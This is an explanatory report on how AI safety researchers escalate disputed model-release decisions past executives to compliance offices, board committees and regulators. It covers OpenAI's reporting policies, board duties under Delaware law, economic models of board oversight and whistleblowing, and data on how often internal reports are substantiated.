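# Internal whistleblowing and board escalation in AI safety disputes

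## What is internal escalation, and when does it count as working?

Internal escalation means taking a concern past the manager or executive who rejected it to someone higher or more independent in the same organisation. It overlaps with whistleblowing. In perhaps the most common definition, written by Janet Near and Marcia Miceli in 1985 and quoted by a Canadian government office in *The Sound of Silence*, whistleblowers are present or former members of an organisation who disclose "illegal, immoral, or illegitimate practices" under their employer's control to someone who may be able to act. In debates about AI, "whistleblower" also covers people who report a danger even if no one has broken a rule.

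Companies that build the most capable AI systems employ staff to check models for dangerous abilities before release. Sometimes these staff conclude that a release is unsafe, while the executives in charge consider it safe enough. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, dismissed three safety researchers around the start of October 2026 for what it called a breach of trust, while the researchers accused the company of putting corporate interests before safety, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

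### The path of one concern

In a hypothetical case, a company gives a researcher three weeks to test whether a new model can help an attacker break into computer networks. After nine days, it ends the tests to keep the launch date. No result from the completed tests crosses the company's danger threshold. But the researcher expected trouble in the unfinished part, in which skilled testers would each have had several days to try to coax the model into an attack.

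Her manager hears the concern first. A manager can find the team more computing time, run a few of the missing tests before Thursday or add a warning to the test report, but has no say over the launch date. The safety lead, who is responsible for the company's risk findings as a whole, can recommend a delay. OpenAI has a staff body with a similar role, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which OpenAI (2025) described in an update on its voluntary safety commitments as assessing risks and safeguards and "making recommendations to leadership". The executive in charge of the launch makes the decision, and can postpone it, restrict who gets the model, or go ahead. Suppose the executive reads the recommendation and goes ahead because the finished tests were clean, a competitor is about to release, and the company can watch for misuse afterwards.

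Internal escalation begins when the researcher goes past that executive. Her next stop may well be the compliance office, which checks whether the company follows the law and its own rules. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) encourages staff to raise safety concerns in normal working discussions, and lets them escalate at any time to the Compliance team, by name or through an anonymous line. The team reviews the concern with subject-matter experts. It may conclude that the right people have made the decision or are making it, or it may pass the concern up to senior leadership, the SAG or a committee of the board. The policy doesn't give Compliance the power to stop the launch, but Compliance decides whether to tell the people who can stop it about the missing tests.

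The board committee is the first body on the escalation path that can overrule the chief executive. OpenAI has said that its committee, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), can delay a release until the company resolves safety concerns.

The researcher can also go to an outside authority. OpenAI tells staff that they may do this without notifying the company, and points them to the California Attorney General's hotline for, among other things, "potentially catastrophic safety issues". A regulator can demand documents and open an inquiry. California's Attorney General did so in the autumn of 2026 with an investigative subpoena to OpenAI about cybersecurity incidents, as Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*. Such an inquiry is unlikely to settle a dispute within days.

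A journalist can decide only whether to publish. Publication may embarrass the company into a delay, but the researcher takes a larger legal risk by going to the press. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI, whom Nolan quotes, interprets existing law as protecting Californian staff who disclose to the government, to law enforcement or inside the company, but not those who go to the press or to private third parties. European Union law protects somewhat more disclosures. According to the EU appendix of OpenAI's policy, a public disclosure may be protected there if, for instance, an earlier report did not lead to appropriate action in time or the danger to the public is imminent.

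### Misconduct and disagreement

The researcher could make two different complaints. If she alleges that the executive broke the company's testing rules, she is reporting misconduct, and an investigator can use documents and interviews to determine whether he did. If she accepts that he followed the rules but argues that he misjudged the danger, she is disagreeing with him about risk. Both have read the same results and may be acting in good faith. The company's files cannot show who is right, because the dispute is about what the model would have done in tests that nobody ran.

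OpenAI handles misconduct reports and AI safety concerns separately. It defines misconduct as conduct that violates law, regulation or company policy, or that endangers health and safety at work. An AI safety concern is any good-faith concern that its technology could harm customers, third parties or society. When someone reports misconduct, the company aims to acknowledge the report within two business days, checks the investigating team for conflicts of interest, gathers documents, interviews those involved, determines whether a violation occurred, and gives the reporter an update within 30 days. A safety concern gets a review that is "not considered a formal investigation", to check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. A reviewer could conclude that they are without forming a view on whether the model is dangerous, although in the invented case the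 missing tests are information that someone should have had.

Most AI safety disputes are probably disagreements about risk. This is inferred more from the state of the rules than from any count, because many disputes never become public. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, quote a 2024 open letter in which current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that "many of the risks we are concerned about are not yet regulated". They also describe a hypothetical company whose own tests show that its new model can, with some manipulation, plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from competitors, the company releases the model with safeguards that staff think anyone could get around, and publicly misrepresents the test results. Even with these false statements, Bullock and Arnold find it "highly uncertain" that the company has broken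 the law. Without the false statements, the dispute would be about whether the safeguards were good enough.

That was in mid-2025, and California has since passed a law on frontier AI, SB 53. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, points out that OpenAI now risks penalties under SB 53 if it fails to comply with its own published Frontier Governance Framework. A written commitment can turn a disagreement into a reportable breach, but only if the wording is firm. OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework, its rules for deciding when a model is safe to release, says the company works with outside parties to test models and safeguards. In the newer document, as the group reads it, the company "may solicit and obtain input". An executive who skipped outside testing would arguably be departing from the older framework, but the newer one would leave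 that choice to the executive, so staff who objected would have only a disagreement to raise.

A channel designed for misconduct suits such a disagreement badly. The investigator asks whether someone broke a rule, and in the researcher's case the correct answer may be no, so the case closes without addressing the danger. Compliance staff know how to take statements and trace documents, but evaluating the results of a cyberattack test takes a specialist, and the available specialists may well work for the executive whose decision is in question. A misconduct case also requires accusing someone, and staff will hesitate to put a respected colleague under investigation for what they think is an honest mistake. Thirty days is a reasonable time to investigate expenses fraud, but it is far too long when a launch is days away.

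OpenAI has some justification for its lighter review. It says it prefers normal working channels because resolving safety concerns "can be a high context endeavor", and a compliance officer is indeed poorly placed to overrule engineers on an engineering question. That is a good argument for sending the question to independent engineers, which is roughly what the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does with dissent among its own staff. Under the NRC's (2023) directive on its Differing Professional Opinion Program, an employee who disputes a settled agency position submits a written statement, which includes the possible consequences if the agency does not adopt the employee's view. The employee may also propose members for the review panel, which is made up of experts independent of the disputed issue. A senior official then decides and gives reasons, and the employee can appeal to the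 head of operations or, in some cases, to the commissioners. The directive forbids reprisals. Allegations of misconduct go to the Inspector General instead, so employees can have their dissent heard without accusing anyone of misconduct.

The NRC's procedure was slow, with a target of 135 business days, about six months, that the agency did not always meet. In March 2026 it cut the target to between 11 and 21 business days, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). Staff use the formal channels for differing views at most about ten times a year, and the agency's head of operations, Mike King, thinks many of those cases have little bearing on safety. A companion process for positions still in draft is closer to the researcher's situation, and its new target is 11 to 15 business days. Even that would run past the launch date unless the company agreed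 to wait.

### What a board does, and for whom

A company's executives are the employees who run it from day to day, and they answer to the board of directors. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* provisions, which apply to OpenAI's company because it is a Delaware corporation, the business is managed "by or under the direction of" the board, and the board hires and fires the executives. Some directors are executives themselves. An independent director is not an executive and has no material tie to the company, though the board often decides which ties are material. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI's board has authority to decide whether an outside relationship compromises a director's independence. A board committee is a smaller group of directors with a particular job, such as overseeing safety.

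*The Delaware Way*, a guide from the State of Delaware, explains two duties that directors owe the company and its stockholders. The duty of loyalty requires directors not to put their own interests first and to make good-faith efforts to ensure that the company has policies for obeying the law and that senior managers follow them. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before deciding and to critically review what management gives them. Under the business judgment rule, courts uphold a decision that directors made carefully, in good faith and without a conflict of interest, even if it later proves unwise. Courts find a breach of the duty of care only where there was gross negligence.

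If the researcher reports that an executive is breaking the law, she is raising something that directors have a legal duty to monitor. But when her concern is that a lawful launch is too dangerous, she is asking them for a business judgement, and they are about equally safe in court whether they side with her or with the executive.

Directors of a public benefit corporation, a form of company Delaware has allowed since 2013, must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. There are few ways to enforce this duty. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* provisions, directors owe no duty to the members of the public who are supposed to benefit, and only stockholders with at least 2% of the shares, or in a listed company $2 million worth if that is less, can sue over the balance.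 Directors satisfy their duties if the decision was informed and disinterested and was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

A Delaware court first ruled on these duties on 29 July 2026, in a dispute over a financing round unrelated to safety. It applied that lenient standard and dismissed the claims, as Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues explain in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*. Directors therefore have good legal protection whether they delay a profitable launch for the public's sake or weigh the same facts and let it go ahead.

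A nonprofit parent can go further, since it can control who the directors are. The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, controls the public benefit corporation that runs OpenAI's business, and the SSC is a committee of the Foundation's board. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that Delaware's Attorney General secured, as a condition of the restructuring that created this arrangement, a rule that the company's directors "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders" on safety and security issues. The Foundation alone appoints those directors and can remove them, and the SSC can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.

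On paper, then, an OpenAI executive could not use lost revenue to defend a Thursday launch before the SSC. He might still argue that the mission suffers if a less careful competitor gets ahead, which would let commercial competition influence the decision anyway. The nonprofit parent and the company are also less separate than the structure suggests. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found that all but one member of the nonprofit's board also sat on the company's board.

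### Four tests

Whether internal escalation worked in a given case comes down to four tests.

1. The concern reaches someone with power over the executive who rejected it.
2. That person or body judges it on its merits.
3. If the concern is sound, the decision changes.
4. The person who raised it comes to no harm.

The process can work even if the researcher loses the argument. Suppose the board committee hears her and the executive separately, asks an expert from another team to look at the missing tests, and learns that earlier tests on a nearly identical model had examined the same questions. The launch goes ahead, and she keeps her job and her projects. Her concern was reasonable but unfounded. Safety staff make mistakes like anyone else, and delays cost money and sometimes cause other harm, so a company that rejects many concerns may be right to do so.

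Now suppose the compliance office closes her report, she goes to a newspaper, and the company postpones the launch out of embarrassment. The public may be safer, but internal escalation has still failed, because nobody with authority over the executive ever considered her concerns.

The third test is the hardest to apply because a good outcome is weak evidence of who was right. If the researcher correctly estimated a one-in-twenty chance of serious harm, nineteen in twenty such launches would still pass without incident, and the executive would look vindicated each time. A fair judgment has to rest on what the two sides knew, or could have found out, before the launch.

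Harm to the reporter can be just as difficult to establish. OpenAI's definition of retaliation includes dismissal, demotion and "a pattern of intentionally isolating you". If the researcher is no longer invited to launch meetings six months later, the reason may be retaliation or an ordinary reorganisation. Either way, some of her colleagues may decide to keep quiet about the next unfinished test. This chilling effect is hard to measure because it consists of reports that nobody makes.

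## Why might a board side with executives when staff are right?

Even an honest, diligent board can take the wrong side in a safety dispute. Many directors have full-time jobs elsewhere and learn most of what they know about the company from the executives they oversee. Staff who know better may keep quiet, or someone above them may not pass their reports on to the board. Economists have modelled each of these problems, mostly with ordinary companies in mind.

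### The right to decide without the facts

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. The model has a principal, such as a board, and an agent, such as management. Several projects look alike at the start, and for each side at least one would be very bad. Both sides can put effort into learning what the projects are worth. The principal succeeds with probability E and the agent with probability e.

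A principal who has the facts picks her favourite project, worth B to her. If only the agent has them, he proposes his own favourite, which is worth αB to her on average. The number α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far their interests agree. She accepts his proposal, because choosing blindly would be worse. Her expected payoff is therefore

E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B − the cost of her own investigation.

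A principal's right to decide changes nothing unless she has found out the facts for herself. She has less reason to investigate the more she trusts the agent (α) and the better informed she expects him to be (e), since the gain from investigating is proportional to 1 − αe. So a board that trusts a capable chief executive will sensibly do little checking, and will be badly placed to notice the one launch on which his interests differ from its own.

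A board is more likely to side with executives wrongly when it is overloaded or short of time. A principal with many subordinates looks less closely at each of them. If she can start investigating only when a proposal arrives, a shorter deadline makes her more likely to approve it without checking, and if her interests and the subordinate's are aligned closely enough, she doesn't check at all. A committee that first hears of a dispute three days before a launch is in that position.

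Aghion and Tirole's basic model assumes that the agent's favourite project always leaves the principal better off than doing nothing. That assumption fits a dangerous launch badly. In a footnote, they consider projects that would harm the principal. If the agent can prove which project is harmful, even an uninformed principal can refuse to approve anything until the agent has ruled that project out. By the same logic, a board that doesn't understand an AI model can still demand evidence of its safety before approving the release. But a director has to be able to verify the evidence, which is hard when the dispute is about what the test results mean.

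Minutes of board meetings suggest that boards rarely overrule executives. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, in *What do Boards Really Do?*, found that directors saw only one option on 99% of the issues they discussed. They disagreed with the chief executive 3.3% of the time and asked for more information or an update on 8% of issues. The minutes came from 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings at nine companies controlled by the Israeli government, according to the US National Bureau of Economic Research's digest of the study, also titled *What Do Boards Really Do?*. These companies may be unusual, and chief executives may avoid proposing what the board would reject. Still, if executives present only a plan to launch on Thursday, directors would have to propose a two-week delay themselves.

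### What a chief executive tells a strict board

Making a board more independent, an obvious remedy, can leave it less informed. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2005) models a board that both advises and monitors the chief executive, and relies heavily on what he tells it for both jobs. He prefers somewhat different projects from the shareholders and values control for its own sake. If he shares what he knows, he gets better advice, but the board also steps in more often, and the more independent it is, the more sharing increases his risk of losing control. If he values control enough, he tells the board nothing once its independence passes a certain level.

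The best board for shareholders depends on how much the CEO values control. If he values control little, they can have a fully independent board and he will still talk to it. If he values control more, they may do best with a friendlier board, as independent as it can be while he keeps talking. If he values control very highly, keeping him talking may require giving up too much oversight, so they choose full independence and accept his silence.

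Adams and Ferreira give practical reasons for a chief executive to resist being overruled, such as losing subordinates' respect and looking weaker to future employers. They quote Joseph Bower, who wrote in a magazine for directors that a formal vote against a chief executive is "tantamount to firing the CEO". Directors who privately agree with staff's objections to a launch may therefore allow it because they see the vote as a decision about whether to keep the chief executive.

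The model leaves out staff who go to the board themselves. It does include a chance that the board learns the facts without the chief executive's help, and internal escalation would raise that chance. Shareholders in the model accept a friendly board only so that the chief executive will keep sharing information, so a board that hears directly from the safety team would lose less by being strict. The model also assumes that directors care about shareholder value, whereas a safety committee exists partly to protect people who own no shares.

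### A thousand launches

Some invented numbers show how much a disputed warning is worth to a board. Suppose a serious flaw affects 10% of launches. Staff escalate 60% of the flawed launches and, by mistake, 10% of the sound ones. The executives then dispute 70% of the true alarms and 90% of the false ones. Out of 1,000 launches, this gives:

| Situation | Flawed | Sound | Chance of a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
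| All launches | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Staff escalate | 60 | 90 | 40% |
| Staff escalate and executives dispute it | 42 | 81 | 34% |
| Staff escalate and executives concede | 18 | 9 | 67% |
| Nobody escalates | 40 | 810 | 5% |

An escalation raises the chance of a flaw from 10% to 40%, since 60 of the 150 escalated launches are flawed. The executives' denial lowers it only to about 34%, because they deny most true alarms as well as most false ones.

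If we assume for now that a delay always leads to a fix, delaying is worthwhile when the chance of a flaw, multiplied by the harm from launching with it, exceeds the cost of the delay. After a disputed escalation, the chance of a flaw is 34%, so the harm has to be more than about three times the cost. For example, if a flawed launch does $100 million of harm, a delay that costs $20 million prevents $34 million of expected harm. With no information from staff either way, the chance would be 10%, and the harm would have to be more than ten times the cost.

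The executives are still right in 81 of the 123 disputes, so a board that asks which side is more likely to be right will back them every time. It will let through 42 flawed launches, at a cost of $4.2 billion, to save $2.46 billion in delays. The directors may not learn from experience that this is a mistake, because most of the warnings they remember will have been false alarms.

Directors can also have all this information and still launch because the company would bear only part of the harm. If the company would bear $40 million of it and the public the rest, the company's expected loss is less than $14 million, and a board that counts only the company's losses will not spend $20 million to avoid it. For this reason, it matters that OpenAI's directors are not allowed to consider stockholders' financial interests on safety questions.

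### A gatekeeper and the employee's sum

Now suppose a gatekeeper between staff and the board, such as a compliance office, forwards one report in three regardless of merit. The board receives 50 reports, of which 20 concern flawed launches. Staff noticed 60% of the flaws, but the board hears about only 20%. Of the reports that arrive, 40% are correct, the same as before, so directors who read them carefully would find no sign that others are missing. Silence is also less reassuring, because a launch the board hears nothing about now has an over 8% chance of being flawed, compared with about 5% when every report gets through.

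A gatekeeper who asks the executives first and forwards only what they concede does slightly worse, passing on 18 of the 100 flaws. The board would never hear about an unresolved dispute. An expert gatekeeper could do much better. If 40 of its 50 reports were correct, the board would learn of 40 of the 100 flaws.

The gatekeeper also gives the employee less reason to report. She gains from reporting if the chance of changing the decision, multiplied by the value she places on the change, exceeds the chance of retaliation multiplied by the harm it would do her. Suppose the gatekeeper passes on one report in three and the board acts on half of those it receives. Her chance of changing the decision is then one in six. If the chance of retaliation is one in four, she gains only if she values the change at more than one and a half times the harm from retaliation. Without the gatekeeper, that threshold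 falls to half the harm.

A one-in-four risk of retaliation may be optimistic. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, took a random sample from public lists of notable whistleblowers and found that between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation and between 43% and 57% suffered career harm. At a retaliation rate of 60%, the researcher would need to value the change at 3.6 times her potential loss. But these were famous cases in which the report had some effect, and at least 83% of the whistleblowers eventually reported to someone outside the organisation, so the risk from a memo to the compliance office is probably lower.

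Retaliation, however, may be unusually damaging in AI. Beri and Baker point out that staff at top developers may be giving up lucrative careers, and that the industry is small and tight-knit. A safer launch mostly benefits strangers, so a purely self-interested employee would give that benefit little weight. Few whistleblowers seem to be that selfish, since at least 87% of those in the sample acted partly for moral reasons. But moral motives won't help much if employees think nobody will listen, and at least 40% of the sample worried that nobody would act on their report. If half the staff who would have escalated give up, and the gatekeeper still forwards one report in three, the board hears about only 10 of the 100 flaws.

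### Buying silence

Executives can also pay managers to keep quiet. *Earnings Manipulation and Incentives in Firms* (Friebel and Guriev, 2005) models a chief executive who gains by overstating profits because he holds stock that he can sell soon. Two managers each run a division. If one division fails and he reports that both succeeded, the manager of the failed division can prove that he is lying. She threatens to tell investors, and he pays her part of his gain to keep quiet. The payment grows with her bargaining power and with the amount of short-term stock he holds. It also rewards her for failing, so both managers work less hard. In one numerical example, the chance that a division succeeds drops from 50% to 31%.

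A chief executive can keep managers quiet without bribing them after the fact. He can give them short-term stock from the beginning, which Friebel and Guriev describe as making them "accomplices". He can also promote the manager who has the evidence, or overlook her own misconduct, since she then can't accuse him without exposing herself.

Equity could have a similar effect on safety staff even if the company grants it only to recruit and keep them. A researcher whose shares would lose value if the launch slipped has a reason to accept the executive's assurances. The bribe fits AI safety disputes less well because it requires hard proof of a lie. Staff might have that proof if a company misreported its test results, but not if the dispute is about how to judge risk. In the model, the two managers also cannot share information, while safety researchers often work in teams and would be harder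 to buy off one at a time.

### Reports that nobody can verify

Investigating every report a board receives can stop staff from reporting. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2019), in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, model a principal who relies on a monitor, the potential whistleblower, to say whether an agent is misbehaving. She cannot verify the monitor's reports, and the agent can credibly threaten to retaliate if she intervenes. If she intervenes only after a report, the agent can infer from her intervention that the monitor has spoken. He can therefore threaten to retaliate specifically for reporting, which keeps the monitor silent.

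The principal does better to blur the connection between reports and interventions. She should sometimes not intervene after a report, and she can also intervene when nobody has reported anything. In the example of 1,000 launches, if a board without a gatekeeper reviewed only the 150 escalated launches, each review would reveal that someone had escalated. If it also reviewed a random 20% of the other 850, it would carry out 320 reviews, and fewer than half would follow an escalation. The random reviews would cover about 8 of the 40 flawed launches that staff had missed or kept quiet about.

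In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023) tested a related idea at a Bangladeshi clothing company. One version of their survey recorded a random share of answers as complaints whatever the worker said, so no recorded complaint proved that a worker had complained. The researchers surveyed 2,245 workers and chose at random who got which version, according to VoxDev, a website on development economics. Under the version that added random complaints, reports of physical harassment rose by 290% from a base of 1.5%, and reports of sexual harassment by 271% from 1.8%. Managers can use the method to learn how common a problem is, but it would be much less useful for deciding whether a particular model is safe to release.

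Deniability is also harder to arrange in a safety dispute. The executive has usually heard the researcher's objection already, perhaps in a meeting with ten other people. Random reviews might hide who went to the board if several of them agreed with her, but if she was the only one who objected, he will guess it was her.

Severe consequences for the accused can weaken reports further. *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) models one person who might abuse several others. When the punishment is large compared with what the abuser gains, each victim becomes more willing to report if others do, and the reports can become almost useless as evidence. One remedy the paper proposes is a lighter punishment. Safety disputes usually involve no crime, but a board that can postpone a launch without condemning anyone may similarly receive more warnings, and more reliable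 ones, than a board whose only serious response is to remove an executive.

### The case for deferring to executives

Even in the example, 90 of the 150 escalations are false alarms, and a higher false-alarm rate could easily make launching the better choice. If staff escalated 30% of sound launches instead of 10%, a disputed escalation would mean only a 15% chance of a flaw, and a $20 million delay to avoid $100 million of harm would cost more than it saved on average. Making it safer to report might increase false alarms. In a laboratory experiment, Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2017), in *Whistle-Blower Protection*, found that easily available protection produced more truthful reports and more fraudulent ones, and that the fraudulent reports weakened prosecutors' incentive to investigate. Too many mistaken warnings from honest but overcautious researchers could similarly make a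 board less willing to listen.

Executives also deserve more deference if they have a record of admitting problems. If they disputed only 30% of true alarms and still disputed 90% of false ones, their denial would lower the chance of a flaw from 40% to 18%, and the board should launch. A board could estimate these rates from past disputes, but a company that releases a few major models a year will take a long time to have enough of them. The board would also have to find out which alarms were true, and an uneventful launch doesn't prove that an alarm was false.

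Two more weeks of testing might not find the flaw. If testing would catch it only half the time, the benefit in the original example drops from $34 million to $17 million, which is less than the delay costs. Some of that cost may fall on users who need the product. Customers could also switch to a competitor with weaker safeguards, in which case the delay might not make the public any safer.

A specialist may see only some of the effects of releasing a model. Someone who spends all day trying to make a model write malicious code is well placed to judge whether it can do so, but less well placed to judge how many defenders would use the same model to repair their systems. Executives are responsible for weighing the harm against the benefit. They can do this badly, and their bonuses may depend on the launch, but a specialist's expertise doesn't automatically extend to the whole decision.

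A board may also worry about leaks. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists the disclosure of trade secrets and the misuse of information to compromise safety and security among the concerns that whistleblowing rules must manage. Leaked instructions for getting around a model's safeguards, for example, would help attackers. This is a good reason to be careful about outside disclosure, but a weak reason to keep such details from the board, since directors already handle confidential information.

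Overruling people too often can discourage them. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an agent who expects interference puts less effort into finding good projects. Aghion and Tirole suggest that a superior can build a reputation for intervening only on important matters. A board could then leave most launches to the executives and still step in when the possible harm is very large.

Directors often cannot judge the technical claims on either side, but they can hire someone who can. Suppose an outside expert charges $2 million and correctly identifies 80% of flawed launches and 80% of sound ones. If the board delays only when the expert finds a flaw, each disputed escalation costs about $17 million on average, including the fee, the delays and the harm from flaws the expert misses. Always delaying would cost $20 million, and always launching would cost $34 million. The saving depends on the expert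 making different mistakes from the executives, because an expert who merely repeats their opinion adds a $2 million fee and no new information.

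## How often do internal reports lead to a correction?

No large study reports how often an internal report removes the hazard it describes. Researchers have mostly measured the steps around a correction, such as whether the company answers, whether an investigator agrees, and what happens to the reporter. Companies confirm between a quarter and a half of the internal reports they investigate. That is close to the 40% of escalations that were correct in the example of 1,000 launches, but real reports are mostly about problems such as harassment, theft and broken rules, and seldom about a possible future danger.

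### What investigators confirm

NAVEX, which sells hotlines and case-management software, probably has the largest set of records. Its *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. At the median organisation, investigators substantiated 44% of the reports they could reach a conclusion on, meaning they found them wholly or partly true.

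NAVEX excludes cases that closed for lack of information from its substantiation rate, which raises the rate. If an organisation closes 100 reports, 30 of them for lack of information, and confirms 31 of the other 70, its substantiation rate is 44%, although it confirmed only 31% of all the reports it closed. Rates also vary widely, from 8% or less at a tenth of organisations to 83% or more at another tenth.

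Australia's corporate regulator, ASIC (2025), found a lower rate. It questioned 134 companies about the 8,095 disclosures they received in the year to June 2025. The companies judged that 39% of these qualified for protection under Australian whistleblower law, and on average they substantiated 24% of the qualifying ones. The two rates are hard to compare because NAVEX counts reports of every kind and ASIC relied on companies' own accounts. Organisations that pay for NAVEX's software may also take reports more seriously than most.

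Organisations confirm safety reports more often than the average report. In NAVEX's data, they confirmed 64% of reports about health and safety and 69% of those about product quality and safety, compared with 45% of those about harassment. An investigator can inspect a blocked fire exit or a faulty part, but a prediction about an AI model is much harder to check, so AI safety staff should not expect organisations to confirm 69% of their reports.

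The median organisation confirmed 50% of named reports and 34% of anonymous ones, perhaps because investigators can put further questions to a named person. In the median organisation, only 31% of anonymous reporters returned to the system to follow up. Reports made outside the web and telephone lines, generally in person, had the highest confirmation rate, at 60%. Managers may write down only the conversations they already think are serious, which would raise that rate.

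The speed of an investigation may also affect whether it confirms a report. The companies in ASIC's survey that typically finished an investigation in under three weeks confirmed 15% of reports on average, while slower companies confirmed between 26% and 33%. Only four companies were that fast, and they may have had weaker cases. Still, the pattern is a reason to be wary when an investigator facing a launch deadline quickly rejects a report. NAVEX's median case took 28 days in 2025, up from 21 the year before.

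Even a confirmed report may leave the hazard in place. Of the companies ASIC questioned, 42% said the most common result of a substantiated report was disciplinary action, 24% said it was staff education or training, and 7% said they usually took no action. Discipline can stop theft or harassment, but when staff think an executive's lawful decision is dangerous, the correction would be a different decision, and these figures don't measure how often reports lead to one.

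### Whether anyone answers

Some lawyers suspect that companies set up hotlines for show. Soltes (2018) tested this in *The Difficulty of Being Good* by putting four questions to the hotlines of nearly all the companies in a random sample of 250 large listed US firms. The questions, asked over two months, were about possible bribery, manipulated accounts, harassment and discrimination.

One company in five had at least one obstacle on its telephone, web or email hotline, such as a disconnected number or a dead link. One supposedly anonymous address accepted only messages from identifiable company email accounts. More than 90% of companies replied in reasonable time once a question got through, which suggests that few ignore their hotlines altogether.

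Soltes asked for guidance about things that might happen, accused nobody, and did not answer the companies' requests for more detail, so the test could measure replies but not corrections. A company can reply well and still fail to correct problems. Soltes quotes an audit manager at the security company ADT who found more than seven hotline calls, going back two years, that nobody had properly investigated. The manager estimated that a scheme that cost the company over $100,000 might have cost $7,000 if someone had acted on the first call.

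The bribery question comes closest in this literature to a dispute about judgement. In it, a city council member wants to use the company's car park for his child's school, and might later influence planning decisions that affect the company. Most companies asked for more information. Of the 46 that answered outright, 52% approved the request and 47% refused it. Compliance offices split almost evenly on identical facts, and there is little reason to expect more agreement about whether an AI model is safe enough to release.

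### Fines and lawsuits

*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) examined nearly two million internal reports to more than 1,000 listed US companies and found that companies with more reports later had fewer and smaller government fines and serious lawsuits. We would expect this if reports lead companies to fix problems, but the effect was modest. In a 2018 version of the study, a one-standard-deviation increase in use of the reporting system was associated with 3.8% fewer pending lawsuits and 9.1% lower settlements, according to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*.

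Early correction would explain the result, since managers who hear about a problem in time can deal with it before it reaches a court. But well-run companies might have both more reports and fewer lawsuits for other reasons. Stubben and Welch found that more profitable companies with stronger governance used their internal reporting systems more (Audit Analytics, *Considering Internal Whistleblower Systems When Evaluating External Risk*, 2019). They could not read the reports, so they could not compare companies that received good warnings with companies that merely received many.

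NAVEX supplied the study's data and has a commercial interest in the finding. Its brochure *Strength in Numbers* (2018) presented the study as evidence that use of internal reporting goes with "improved business performance". NAVEX's interest is a reason to want the study repeated with other data, but not to dismiss it, because Stubben and Welch are academics and published it in a peer-reviewed journal.

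The result is also weak evidence about AI safety disputes. About 55% of the reports concerned personnel matters and 8% workplace safety. Fines and lawsuits mostly follow when someone has broken the law or suffered harm. A company that ignores a sound warning, lawfully releases a dangerous model and happens to cause no harm would score as well on this measure as one that heeded the warning.

### From the manager to the regulator

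People who raise a concern often have to do it more than once. In *Whistleblowing as a protracted process*, Vandekerckhove and Phillips (2017) studied advisers' notes from a British advice line, Public Concern at Work, on 868 people who had contacted it in 2009 or 2010 and had raised a concern at least once. Nine in ten had gone first to someone inside the organisation, usually their line manager (52%) or higher management (22%). Of all 868 people, 484 tried a second time, 142 a third and 22 a fourth. Even at the third attempt, 60% raised the concern inside the organisation.

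Vandekerckhove and Phillips report that in two surveys of Australian public servants from the Whistling While They Work research project, 97% of whistleblowing began inside the organisation and 90% never left it. The average number of attempts was 1.9 in one survey and 4.3 in the other, which recorded the sequence of reports differently.

For each attempt, Vandekerckhove and Phillips recorded whether the caller thought the attempt was working. The table shows the percentage who said the wrongdoing had stopped or that they had confidence in the investigation, and the number of cases used to calculate each percentage.

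| Who received the concern | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Line manager | 11% of 349 | 14% of 50 |
| Higher management | 20% of 153 | 13% of 113 |
| Audit, compliance or HR | 38% of 21 | 31% of 26 |
| Regulator | 53% of 19 | 59% of 32 |
| Other outside body | 64% of 14 | 53% of 32 |

Most of these successes are investigations that the caller trusted, and very few are corrections. The notes record a result for 69 approaches to regulators over the first three attempts, and callers said the wrongdoing had stopped in only two of them. Some callers probably rang the advice line before the regulator finished its work.

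The low figures for managers are partly an artefact of the sample, which leaves out most of the managers' successes because someone whose manager fixes the problem has no reason to ring an advice line. Regulators may also look more effective than they are if mainly people with strong evidence go to them. The earlier research that Vandekerckhove and Phillips review has mixed results. A study of 33 legal cases about dismissed whistleblowers found that those who had reported outside their organisation were more likely to bring about an investigation or a remedy, but three field studies of US federal employees and North American auditors found no significant difference.

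Most callers who used a compliance or audit channel had already told a manager, so management could guess whose report had prompted the investigation even if the channel kept the name confidential.

About one case in eight ended in a formal grievance, which rarely went well for the caller. Vandekerckhove and Phillips consider this procedure unsuitable because it makes the employee prove the complaint. They see the whistleblower as a witness who should only have to pass information to the people responsible for acting on it. By the same reasoning, a safety researcher shouldn't have to prove that a model is dangerous before the company agrees to run the missing tests.

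### Reports against senior people

AI safety disputes usually set the reporter against a senior executive, but none of these data sets gives a substantiation rate for reports against senior executives. NAVEX sorts its cases by subject, channel and size of organisation, but has no chapter on the rank of the accused. In the British sample, the alleged wrongdoer outranked the reporter in 72% of cases, but Vandekerckhove and Phillips do not compare outcomes by rank.

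The closest thing to a breakdown by type of report comes from Stubben and Welch. According to Audit Analytics, they found that companies reviewed reports alleging management involvement more often than other types, such as personnel complaints. This is mildly encouraging, but "management" can mean a shift supervisor, and a company that reviews a report may still not uphold it.

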